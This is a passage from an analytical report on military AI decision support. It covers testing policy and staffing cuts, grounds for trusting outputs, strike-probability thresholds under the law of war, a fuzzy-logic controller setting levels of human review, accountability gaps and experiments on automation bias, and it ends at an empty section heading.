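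Britain's main document is Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It applies to AI in general, from office tools to weapons. The main parts of the ministry have to appoint senior officers for responsible AI, and project teams have to manage ethical, safety and security risks throughout a system's life. The British directive makes it easier to identify who must answer for a decision, while the US manual gives testers more specific instructions about data. A force could sensibly adopt both approaches, but it would still need to argue for a particular failure rate.

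### Fewer testers and faster fielding

The US rules depend on people to enforce them, and the Pentagon has cut the office that oversees operational testing. Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983 to give independent advice on whether weapons work. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian workforce. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that authorised civilian positions fell from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30. The number had risen to 45 by January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

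Over the same period, the number of programs the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some programs left because they had finished testing, merged or ended, so the staff cuts do not explain the whole drop. Remaining staff told GAO that they had more programs to assess, sometimes in unfamiliar fields, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented faults. A work stoppage on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) notes that GAO identified a risk, not a confirmed case of a faulty system reaching troops.

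The division that promotes responsible AI is also understaffed. It had filled three of its ten positions by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 actions in the department's responsible AI plan were incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations on staffing and oversight but had not carried them out by 22 October, KJZZ reports.

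Policy has meanwhile moved towards faster adoption. According to War on the Rocks, a strategy from January 2026 called for adopting leading AI models within 30 days of their release and created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by statute. The board could presumably waive any part of the testing manual that no law requires. If testers are ready on the first day and nothing goes wrong, they can complete 299 trials in 30 days by running ten a day, but 2,995 trials would require 100 a day.

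Hegseth argues that delay is dangerous too. In November 2025 he said the Pentagon meant "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", Military Times reports. In a January speech he said the risks of moving too slowly in military AI outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment". He also argued that the testing office had redundant functions and that the changes would save $300 million a year.

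There are strong reasons to field systems quickly. A soldier may die for lack of a useful tool because testers wanted another six months, and that death will not appear in any test report. The corrected Patriot software reached Dhahran on 26 February 1991, the day after the Scud hit. Field use also produces evidence that no laboratory can. Soldiers using Maven, for example, noticed that it had trouble with the weather. Even GAO wants faster testing, and in December 2025 it urged the Pentagon to update its test policies so that troops could get weapons sooner, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025).

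Critics reply that faulty equipment also kills people and wastes money. Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* argues that the cost of fielding faulty weapons will eventually far exceed any savings from the cuts. War on the Rocks takes a middle position, calling the removal of old barriers overdue but insufficient and warning that operators will avoid a model if nobody has established where it fails. It also reports that the department missed its July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects, even with the barriers gone. Testing rules were therefore probably not the only cause of delay.

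In March the Pentagon requested proposals for a common test system that could compare people alone, AI alone and the two together, including under simulated network failures (Peck 2026, *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned*). Such a system could make testing faster and better, but a working tool is still a long way off.

The case for learning in the field is strongest when mistakes are visible and reversible. If a classifier mistakes a crane for a launcher and sends a drone to photograph it, the headquarters loses some flying time but gains a labelled image. If the same classifier contributes to a strike on a clinic, the mistake can't be undone, and the headquarters may record the clinic as a destroyed launcher. A new version can therefore start by directing drones, or by running unseen beside the old one while staff compare the two. The headquarters can then gather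 evidence at the pace of real operations before it lets the new version recommend attacks. People have to check the outcomes, so the cuts to testing staff are hard to reconcile with faster fielding.

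## Setting the conditions for relying on an output

Test results show how often a system was right under test conditions. A commander still has to decide whether to act on a particular output, and the evidence needed to justify acting on it depends on the claim it contains.

### Claims that people can check

Staff can often check the claim that an object is a launcher by sending a drone. The claim that the enemy is preparing to withdraw is harder to check. If the enemy stays, it may have changed its mind, or it may never have meant to leave. The claim that a plan is the best one available is harder still to check, because a headquarters carries out only one plan and never learns how the others would have gone.

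Pfaff describes this difference using the terms "puzzle" and "mystery", from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle has a right answer, and more data or computing power can bring people closer to it. A mystery has no objectively correct solution, so staff look for the most plausible explanation and keep revising it.

His monograph opens with a mystery of this kind. Software flags a group of armoured vehicles spaced too widely for a defence and too irregularly for an attack. Soldiers at the operations centre suspect a feint, or a screen for something valuable such as air defences. They look for radio signals and supply trucks that would fit one idea or the other.

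The line between the two is not sharp. Whether aircrews hit any real Scud launchers in 1991 was a puzzle, but the US Air Force could never solve it. Staff can also turn many judgements about enemy intent into predictions they can check. For instance, if the enemy is about to withdraw, its fuel trucks should start moving to the rear within two days. Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and their colleagues scored thousands of people's forecasts of world events in tournaments that US intelligence sponsored from 2011. A headquarters could score software's predictions the same way. Scoring would not cover the choice between plans, or judgements so unusual that nobody has similar predictions to compare them with.

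### Three grounds for trust

#### Past reliability

The most familiar reason to believe an output is that the system has usually been right. Pfaff discusses a formal version of this idea, computational reliabilism, which relies on four indicators: developers have verified and validated the model, it works in a variety of circumstances, it has a known history of successes and failures, and experts consider its assumptions adequate.

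He objects that past performance offers little assurance in a new situation, and that an output can be true without being useful. For identifications, the first objection is a reason to keep testing under new conditions, such as the snow in the classifier example, but hardly a reason to stop using track records.

The objection is much stronger for plans. Suppose the invented headquarters has followed 20 machine-made plans and 14 have succeeded. Even if all 20 situations had been alike, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. The staff also can't tell from the record whether their own plans would have done better. Exercises help because staff can try several plans against the same scenario, but a simulated enemy does only what its programmers thought of.

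#### Agreement with experienced judgement

When nobody can check an output, people tend to ask whether it looks right to an experienced officer. This is reasonable up to a point. Suppose the officer and the software each answer yes-or-no questions about the enemy correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree 58% of the time, and when they agree they will be right 84% of the time.

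That gain disappears if the software learned from the staff's own past estimates or tends to tell users what they want to hear. If it always repeated the commander's opinion, the two would always agree but be right only 70% of the time. In *Trust in AI*, a paper from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, Balis and O'Neill (2022) note that commanders sometimes demand new intelligence when the original does not support their preconceptions, a practice they call "decision-based evidence making".

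Experienced people can also share a mistaken belief. In 1973 senior Israeli intelligence officers believed that Egypt would not start a war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep into Israel. They explained away the build-up along the Suez Canal, and Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October. A headquarters that accepted only the outputs its senior officers found convincing would have rejected a correct warning. Disagreement between the software and experienced officers is therefore a reason to investigate, and may be the most useful thing the software provides.

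#### Fit with the environment

Pfaff's alternative is to assess how well the whole arrangement fits its environment, which he explains by comparing a military system to a living thing. A mosquito survives with far simpler senses than a person's, and a predator needs to catch only some of its prey. Likewise, a military system needs to fit its environment well enough, by which he means better than its competitors do. He proposes 13 measures, which staff would rescore in every decision cycle to track changes.

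| Kind of fit | Measure | What staff would assess |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | Fidelity | Whether the displays match the situation at the right level of detail |
| | Efficiency and survivability | Whether the system gets its data without excessive resources or signals that the enemy can detect |
| | Scalability and flexibility | How easily it takes in new data and moves between the three data layers |
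| | Anomaly and trend detection | How many real anomalies it flags, and how many of its flags are false |
| | Uncertainty representation | How clearly it shows the limits of its knowledge |
| | Intelligibility | Whether its output helps people understand the situation |
| Inferential | Plausibility | How well an explanation accounts for the evidence, compared with its rivals |
| | Coherence | Whether the explanation is consistent with itself and with existing knowledge |
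| | Contextual fit | Whether it uses the variables that matter in the current situation |
| | Action-guiding value | Whether it reduces doubt enough for a timely decision |
| Output and adaptive | Output quality | Whether the resulting decisions are appropriate, correct, timely and consistent |
| | Feedback responsiveness | How well the system learns from results |
| | Reassessment capacity | Whether it can produce alternatives, weigh competing goals and foresee side effects |

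Pfaff says an assessment could include these measures, but he reports no test of them. The monograph came out in August 2026, so other researchers have had little time to try them.

Some of the measures are ready to use. For anomaly detection, Pfaff suggests the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct (P) and the share of real cases found (R) as 2PR ÷ (P + R). The invented classifier scores 0.46 alone and 0.78 with the radio-signal rule. Most of the other measures depend on people's opinions. Operators would score plausibility, for example, so that measure still relies on experienced judgement. He also concedes that staff can fully assess output quality only after they have carried out the decision, which is too late to help the commander make it.

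Pfaff also wants designers to aim for cognitive resonance alongside fit, which raises a further difficulty. He takes the term from Attila Putnoki and Tamás Orosz, who define it as the match between a system's recommendations and the decision-maker's preferences and expectations, on a scale from 0 to 1. A system could therefore score 1 by telling its user exactly what they wanted and expected to hear. Unless staff also measure something independent of the user, aiming for resonance encourages the weakness that Pfaff criticises in relying on experience.

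He is more convincing when he warns that a good fit can undermine itself. His example, from the philosopher Tommaso Bertolotti, is the Natufian hunters who killed only male gazelles and chose the largest, until the animals had shrunk so much that the herd was no longer an effective source of food. In the launcher search, a headquarters that strikes whatever transmits will teach the enemy not to transmit. Records of past accuracy would show this only after accuracy had fallen, whereas staff who were asking about fit might anticipate it.

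A fair test of the measures would give several staff teams different systems in the same exercise. Observers would score the fit before they knew the results, and researchers would check whether those scores predicted success better than accuracy records did. Until someone does this, the measures are a useful list of things to discuss, but a high score is weak evidence that a plan is good.

### Acting without an explanation

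Suppose planning software in the invented headquarters recommends moving the rocket battery to a valley that every officer considers a poor position. The software did well in exercises, but nobody can work out why it recommended the valley.

Pfaff argues that commanders don't need total explainability. They already trust tools whose inner workings they don't understand, because the tools are calibrated and used within set procedures and a professional culture of checking. He adds that, unlike these tools, AI also affects what staff notice and treat as urgent. Balis and O’Neill go a little further. They point out that an explanation is only a story about a decision and may not be true, and that demanding explanations keeps armed forces from using more powerful systems. They think rigorous testing may be enough, but that without adequate testing the user would be showing "blind trust".

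An operator who knows only that the software is usually right can't tell which outputs are mistaken. Pfaff and colleagues wrote in 2023 that designers should do their best to make outputs explainable at least to the operator, who has to notice possible mistakes and investigate them in time.

Whether testing can justify relying on an output without an explanation depends on how closely the tests resemble the decision. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that commentators took for a mistake, and it went on to win the game. Anyone who had insisted on an explanation would have rejected a good move. But AlphaGo had practised on an enormous number of games with fixed rules and an undisputed winner, and no planning software has a comparable record in war.

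Staff can often show that an action is sound without knowing how the software chose it. If the software recommends moving a battery to a valley, for example, they can check whether the valley has a usable road, whether enemy radar covers it and which targets are in range from there. If the results are favorable, the commander has reasons to make the move, and the software's calculations matter much less. If they aren't, the recommendation is still reason enough to scout the valley.

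An attack needs stronger justification than a change of position. A military lawyer has to know what military advantage and civilian harm the commander expects, and the software's recommendation does not establish either. A commander can reasonably act on an unexplained identification if the system has a good record in the same conditions. But an unexplained proposal to attack, with no evidence that the staff can assess for themselves, should only prompt further examination.

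### RUSI's five trust points

So far, the argument has concerned the output, but people can also lose confidence in a system earlier or later in the process. Balis and O’Neill list five points where it is crucial to have the right level of trust:

- Deployment: whether society, the armed forces and individual users accept AI for this purpose.
- Data: whether the information going in is accurate and free from enemy interference.
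- Process: how the system handles the data, including the work of the people around it.
- Output: whether decision-makers believe the results enough to act on them.
- Organisation: whether the headquarters has the structure and the checks to make good use of them.

Their examples show how different the points are. In 2018 Google's employees forced the company to withdraw from a military contract, a failure of deployment trust that better software would not have fixed. The French army faced a failure of process trust when its parachute regiments lost confidence in parachutes packed by newly introduced machines. It restored that confidence by making the machine's supervisor jump with a randomly chosen parachute that the machine had packed.

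Balis and O'Neill say that trust at the five points multiplies, so zero trust at any one of them makes overall trust zero. This is a sensible warning, because excellent software does not make up for data that everyone believes the enemy has corrupted, but calculating trust this way would require many assumptions.

Multiplying trust scores requires a scale on which 0.8 means twice as much trust as 0.4, and it is hard to say what that would mean for an attitude like trust. The product also depends on how finely someone divides the list of points. Five points at 0.9 give 0.59. If an analyst splits process trust into software and staff procedures, each at 0.9, the product drops to 0.53 although nothing about the system has changed.

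The points also overlap. An outdated no-strike list lowers trust in both the data and the output, so the product counts the same problem twice. Balis and O'Neill's condition that overall trust should be positive excludes very little, since five points scored at 0.1 each still give a positive product of 0.00001.

A zero also matters more on some points than on others. If the law or the commander forbids a use, the other four points are irrelevant. But an officer who doesn't trust how a classifier works at all can still open the image it marked and confirm that it shows a launcher. The five points are therefore more useful as a checklist, with a headquarters deciding in advance which failures rule out using the system and which ones other evidence can make up for.

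They also measure trust rather than trustworthiness. Balis and O'Neill partly address this concern by proposing "continuing trustworthiness", which would require someone to keep confirming that a system is fit for use. They model the proposal on the rules for keeping aircraft airworthy.

### How probable is probable enough?

For identifications, a commander can go beyond general trust and calculate how likely an output must be to justify acting on it. Let *p* be the probability that a marked object is a launcher, *W* the harm from a wrong strike, and *M* the harm from leaving a real launcher alone.

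If the commander strikes, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *W*, because a strike does harm by mistake only when the object is something else. If the commander does nothing, the expected cost is *p* × *M*. Striking has the lower expected cost when

(1 − *p*) × *W* < *p* × *M*, which rearranges to *p* > *W* ÷ (*W* + *M*).

Suppose the commander of the invented headquarters considers a wrong strike nine times as bad as a missed launcher. The threshold is then 9 ÷ (9 + 1) = 0.9. The marks that passed the radio-signal rule were right 79% of the time before the enemy's decoys began to transmit and 39% afterwards, so neither group justifies a strike. A rate of 79% would be enough only if the commander considered a wrong strike less than about 3.8 times as bad as a missed launcher.

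Commanders can usually also choose to look again. Suppose a second drone flight adds a loss of 0.1 on the same scale, always identifies the object, and gives one launcher in five time to escape. The table gives the expected loss for each choice.

| Probability of a launcher | Strike now | Leave it alone | Look again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 5.49 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| 0.79 | 1.89 | 0.79 | 0.26 |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.29 |

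A second flight is the best choice in all three rows, even at 0.95, which is above the simple strike threshold of 0.9. On these figures, it is the best choice when the probability is between 0.125 and about 0.97, and an immediate strike is best above that range. The 0.9 threshold applies when no further look is possible.

The calculation requires *p* to be the real frequency under current conditions, not just the number on the screen. It also treats all wrong strikes as equally bad. Pfaff and colleagues point out that an 80% chance of a tank leaves a 20% chance of something else, which may or may not be a legitimate target. A commander might reasonably fire in an area where the risk to civilians is low, but might reasonably refuse if the other 20% is the chance of hitting a school bus. The invented headquarters should therefore find out what its wrong marks usually are before it decides how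 heavily to weigh them.

#### The law does not set a price

A more basic objection is that the formula allows a large enough benefit to outweigh civilian deaths. If the commander judged a missed launcher to be four times as bad as a wrong strike, the threshold would fall to 0.2, and the headquarters could fire at objects that were probably not launchers. A commander frightened enough to give missed launchers even more weight could justify firing at almost anything.

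Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to distinguish military objectives from civilians and to do everything feasible to verify what they are attacking. If they are in doubt about whether a person is a civilian, they must treat that person as one. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but since 2023 the Pentagon has also instructed commanders, in its law of war manual, to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

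These duties do not require certainty. In 2003, the UN tribunal that tried Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general who commanded the siege of Sarajevo, asked whether the attacker could reasonably have believed, from the information available, that the target was a combatant. That standard allows some doubt but does not set a percentage. The rule against excessive civilian harm also requires attackers to weigh the expected harm against the expected military advantage.

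A commander can comply with the law and still use the formula, as long as it is used only to raise the standard of evidence. The staff must first meet the legal requirement, no matter how serious the consequences of missing a launcher. They can then use the formula to decide whether to wait for stronger evidence. The duty to verify also supports looking again, so a probability of 0.97 does not justify holding back a drone that could reach the object in time.

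### The Army War College's oversight controller

A threshold helps with one target at a time. In a large battle, satellites and classifiers could produce thousands of possible targets within seconds, and analysts would have to review them one by one while the targets moved away. Pfaff and colleagues propose that the Army develop a fuzzy-logic controller, software that would set how much human checking each target gets.

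The controller's two inputs are the classifier's confidence score and the commander's tolerance for risk, which the commander sets with something like a dimmer switch. Pfaff and colleagues expect commanders to set it low in a city full of civilians, and high in open country or when the enemy is about to overrun friendly troops. Engineers could add other inputs, such as the likelihood of hitting civilians or friendly forces.

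The output is one of three levels of human involvement:

- Maximum: people lead every step, and a person must verify anything the software contributes before the target moves on.
- Moderate: the software carries out the steps, but a person must inspect its work if its confidence is not above a strict limit, such as 95%, or if the estimated chance of unintended harm is not below another, such as 5%.
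- Minimum: the software carries out every step except the last.

At all three levels, a person makes the final decision to validate and authorise the attack.

#### The nine rules

Each input can be low, moderate or high, so there are nine combinations and nine rules. Pfaff and colleagues state the rules for the two extremes in words and show the other seven in a diagram. Low confidence with low risk tolerance calls for maximum involvement, and high confidence with high risk tolerance calls for minimum involvement. The table below, for the invented headquarters, keeps these two rules and marks them with an asterisk. The other seven entries are invented and may differ from those in the monograph.

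| Classifier confidence | Low risk tolerance | Moderate risk tolerance | High risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Maximum* | Maximum | Moderate |
| Moderate | Maximum | Moderate | Minimum |
| High | Moderate | Minimum | Minimum* |

With ordinary cut-offs, a tiny change in score could move a target from one category to another. Fuzzy logic avoids this by letting a value belong partly to two categories. Suppose the headquarters treats scores from 0.50 to 0.70 as fully moderate and scores of 0.95 or more as fully high, with a gradual change in between. A score of 0.90 is four-fifths of the way from 0.70 to 0.95, so it counts as 80% high and 20% moderate. Suppose also that the commander's setting counts as 60% moderate and 40% low.

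Four rules now apply, each to a different degree. One common way to find a rule's weight is to multiply its two memberships. The headquarters counts minimum involvement as 0, moderate as 50 and maximum as 100.

| Confidence and risk tolerance | Weight | Involvement | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| High and moderate | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 0 | 0 |
| High and low | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | 50 | 16 |
| Moderate and moderate | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 50 | 6 |
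| Moderate and low | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 100 | 8 |

The contributions add up to 30. The headquarters assigns minimum involvement to totals below 25 and maximum involvement to totals above 75, so this target gets moderate involvement. Its score of 0.90 is below the 0.95 limit, so an analyst has to open the image.

#### When the score is wrong

Suppose it snows, and the classifier gives another object a score of 0.96. Marks with that score were right 96% of the time in the tests, but in snow only 55% are right. The controller still treats the score as fully high, so with the same risk setting the result is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 50 = 20, which means minimum involvement. No analyst checks this mark or the others like it before the final decision, although nearly half of them are wrong.

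An accurate score of 0.55 would have counted as fully moderate. The result would have been 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 100 = 70, and an analyst would have opened the image because 0.55 is below the 95% limit. Setting the risk tolerance a little lower might not have caught the inflated mark, because both safeguards use the same faulty score, and 0.96 also passes the confidence check under moderate involvement.

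Errors of this size happen. Balis and O'Neill cite a 2021 Defense One report on an Air Force targeting program that rated its own success at 90% when the real figure was more like 25%. Pfaff and colleagues say the controller helps against automation bias because it signals when the machine is uncertain, but a classifier that is wrong with high confidence gives no such signal.

The monograph also contains a good test for this problem. If a classifier's scores are calibrated, analysts should overturn about 20% of the marks it scores at 80%, so a very different rate is a reason to investigate. Unfortunately, the controller takes analysts away from high-scoring marks, where an undetected fault would do the most damage.

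Checking a random sample would fix this. Suppose the invented headquarters produces 200 high-scoring marks a day and sends ten of them, chosen at random, to analysts regardless of the controller's decision. If the scores are sound, analysts will find three or more mistakes among the ten on fewer than one day in a hundred. In the snow, they will find that many on about nine days in ten. The headquarters would probably discover the fault on the first day, after checking only ten extra images.

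The controller does not catch missed launchers, so *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, a paper by Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff on the same controller, also calls for spot checks of images without cues from the software.

Some critics would reject the minimum setting even with perfect scores. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaigning group of academics, wants operators to have full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate and a way to abort the attack. Pfaff and colleagues reply that soldiers rarely have full awareness in any war and can't recall a bullet after firing it. This is a fair answer to the demand for *full* awareness, but it is less convincing about time to deliberate, because the controller is meant to save time and the officer who makes the final decision may be the first person to look at the target.

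### When everyone acted correctly and harm followed

Suppose the invented headquarters has done all of this properly. The developers reported the classifier's error rates honestly, the testers ran their trials in the right season, and the no-strike list is up to date. An analyst opened the image and saw what looked like a launcher under a tarpaulin. The military lawyer and the commander had good grounds to agree, but the object was a crane, and the rocket killed its driver.

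Criminal law is of little help here because, as Pfaff and colleagues explain, guilt for a war crime normally requires both a forbidden act and the intention to commit it. Commanders can also be guilty of their subordinates' crimes if they should have known about and prevented them, but in this case nobody committed a crime. Pfaff and colleagues worry about the resulting "responsibility gap" because rules that nobody enforces tend to die out, and because people who can escape blame by blaming the machine have an incentive to use it more often and to blame it for their own mistakes.

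This gap existed before AI. On 29 August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after analysts mistook an aid worker's car for a terrorist's. An Air Force general found execution errors, confirmation bias and communication failures, but no violation of law, and the Pentagon punished no one. Learning components make it harder to work out who is responsible in such cases because more people contribute to each decision, including contractors whom the commander never meets. The Minab strike led to a similar dispute over who should have noticed that the intelligence was outdated.

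Holding the commander responsible for every harm would close the responsibility gap, but commanders would then avoid the software even where it made fewer mistakes than people do. Pfaff describes, but doesn't resolve, a dilemma in the usual standard, which holds commanders responsible for what they should have known. Applied strictly, it discourages commanders from using any system they can't fully understand. If courts relaxed it to cover only what commanders are able to know, an opaque machine could hide human failures.

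Accountability rests partly on decisions made well before the strike, such as the decisions to set the threshold at 0.9, accept the test results and allow the classifier to run in that season. Pfaff and colleagues intend their controller to help by making commanders answerable for the accuracy of their risk assessments and for proper care of the data. Dividing those duties would be fairer, because a commander can set the risk tolerance sensibly and still be misled by scores that only an engineer could check. For each decision, the headquarters should name one person in advance and give that person the power to stop the system.

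Whoever reviews the strike also has to ask who the errors harm. Suppose the old manual process made 12 wrong strikes in a thousand, one of them on a clinic, and the new system makes six, four of them on clinics. The new system halves the total but quadruples the danger to patients and medical staff. Pfaff and colleagues consider such a system unfair even though it reduces overall harm. They want its users to remove the bias or, if they can't, to allow for it when they set the risk tolerance.

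A government can investigate, admit what happened and compensate the crane driver's family without convicting anyone. The headquarters now knows that its classifier and its analysts can both mistake this model of crane for a launcher. If it changes nothing and hits another one, it can no longer claim that everyone acted correctly.

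## Preparing commanders and staffs to use the system

Many of the safeguards in the invented headquarters end with an officer deciding whether to believe an output. The officer can err by accepting a wrong output or rejecting a right one. Training has to address both errors, because an officer who learns only to be suspicious will dismiss correct warnings.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for over-reliance on software, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available information contradicts it. An officer may make an error of commission by following a wrong recommendation, or an error of omission by overlooking a launcher because the software did not mark it. Under-reliance, or algorithm aversion, means preferring one's own judgement despite evidence that the software is more reliable.

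Counting how often an officer accepts recommendations does not measure either fault. Suppose three officers in the invented headquarters see the same 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong.

| Officer | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 100% | 0% |
| B opens every image | 60 | 4 | 20% | 25% |
| C picks 64 at random | About 51 | About 13 | 64% | 36% |

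B and C accept the same share of recommendations, but C accepts about three times as many wrong ones. A makes the right decision 80 times and B 76 times, so A is slightly more accurate. But if a wrong strike is nine times as bad as a missed launcher, A's 20 wrong strikes are equivalent to 180 missed launchers, while B's 4 wrong strikes and 20 missed launchers are equivalent to 56.

To calculate these rates, researchers need to know what the software advised, what the person decided and what was true. If they also record the person's answer before showing the advice, they can tell whether the advice changed it. In war, people often learn the truth late or never, so a headquarters has to test its staff on cases where it already knows the answer. Some of these cases should include launchers that the software missed, or the test will not detect errors of omission.

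### Why a final check may catch little

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students fly a simulated aircraft, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event that was visible on the instruments, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, while students without it did so 97% of the time. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the instruments contradicted it.

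Mistakes also become harder to notice as they become rarer. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling baggage scans. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. An officer who checks the output of a very accurate classifier has a similar task, because almost all of it is right.

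Time pressure makes this worse. Suppose 10 of 100 recommendations in the invented headquarters are wrong, and the officer has time to open the images behind only 30 of the 100. If the officer spots 70% of the mistakes among those 30, the check catches about two of the ten. Adding a second officer may not help much if each assumes that the other has looked. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know* calls the resulting habit "accept-and-forget thinking", in which leaders assume that the machine has already checked the answer.

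### What the experiments found

#### Identifying aircraft

The largest experiment with a military theme, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten aircraft. In most rounds, they then received advice labelled as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing, and the researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right.

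Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from the algorithm, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, and that they see its limits as they learn more.

The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks, because changing an answer to follow advice is a mistake only when the advice is wrong. Participants were right in only 53% of the practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice.

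In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) looked separately at good and bad advice. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey. Across the easier rounds with AI advice, whether that advice was right or wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice 3.9% of the time, and the comparison group did so 9.0% of the time. When the advice was wrong, the predicted rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

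The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, attitudes to AI and background in AI. They suggest that military education may explain it, which is plausible but unproven. The cadets took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did, and by then far more people had used AI tools.

The results for under-reliance are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that aversion was much more common than bias. But only about half of the advice was correct, so these figures would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine out of ten correct suggestions. More likely, the count includes rounds in which the advice agreed with a cadet's correct first answer, and keeping that answer is not aversion. The cadets' total of 516 rounds is about what one would expect if the count covered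 every easy round with AI advice.

#### Serving personnel

Two experiments with serving personnel point towards under-reliance on the software's advice. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel with a close replica of a real targeting system. According to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when an attack would cause heavy collateral damage. Features that explained the advice reduced the aversion.

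This seriously challenges the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine proposes. However, rejecting more recommendations when more civilians are at risk may simply be good judgement. Similarly, explanations that increase acceptance are an improvement only if people accept more of the right recommendations and no more of the wrong ones.

*Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices*, an article on experiments for the Australian Army's research centre, raises another possibility, that personnel pay little attention to such tools. If so, neither the hopes nor the fears about these tools would be justified until staff started using them.

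Surveys measure what officers say about trust rather than what they do. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, showed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges nine descriptions of a military AI technology in a large war. Features such as the technology's precision, its autonomy and the number of civilians killed varied randomly across the descriptions. The officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to a range from 0 to 1.

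Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise technology and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and software shared control and 0.59 when the technology was fully autonomous. Civilian deaths affected trust most, and it fell to 0.47 when they were highest. One officer wanted more than 95% accuracy from any strike system that left no human to hold accountable.

Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, but the officers were rating a technology in use on a battlefield. An officer who sets a high standard for AI in a survey might still accept a doubtful recommendation when tired. The answers are therefore better evidence of what officers want from a system than of how they will use it.

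#### People and machines together

A person and a machine can, in principle, correct each other's mistakes. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments to find out whether they do. It measured differences in performance with Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual results. A positive value means that the combination did better. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026), an update on generative AI, found similar results.

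| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 370 comparisons from 106 experiments | 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers |
| Combination compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The 2026 figure for the second finding is based on only 171 comparisons, because most of the experiments did not test the AI by itself. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

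A likely reason for the losses, suggested by Vaccaro and colleagues in their 2024 analysis, is that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the software. In one experiment, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time and the AI did so 73% of the time, but the two together reached only 69%. When people classified birds, they were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%.

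A person must still make the legal judgements, so a headquarters can't choose between an officer and the classifier on average accuracy alone. But it can ask its officers to check what they are better placed to know. An officer who has just heard that a construction company is working in the valley can add more than one who looks at the same blurred image as the classifier.

### What laboratory tasks leave out

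The West Point cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1% of their course for completing the survey, and wrong answers put no lives at risk. Lushenko acknowledges that his survey did not reproduce the lack of sleep and the anxiety of a crisis. Fear could make an officer accept a warning without checking it, while tiredness could make the officer less likely to notice one.

People who answer alone also face no pressure from rank. In a headquarters, a junior analyst may have to contradict both the software and a general who likes its advice. In Carnegie Endowment (2024), an expert compares having AI at a national security meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table. A group under time pressure might defer to the AI, and even experienced people might keep their doubts to themselves.

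The laboratory experiments also have no enemy choosing which cases the participants see. In the aircraft experiments, the advice was wrong at random about half the time. Real software should be right far more often, which encourages people to rely on it, and an enemy can then concentrate on the situations where it fails. Laboratory error rates are therefore poor predictors of error rates in war, though the experiments can still help in choosing between two ways of presenting the same advice.

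### Iran Air Flight 655

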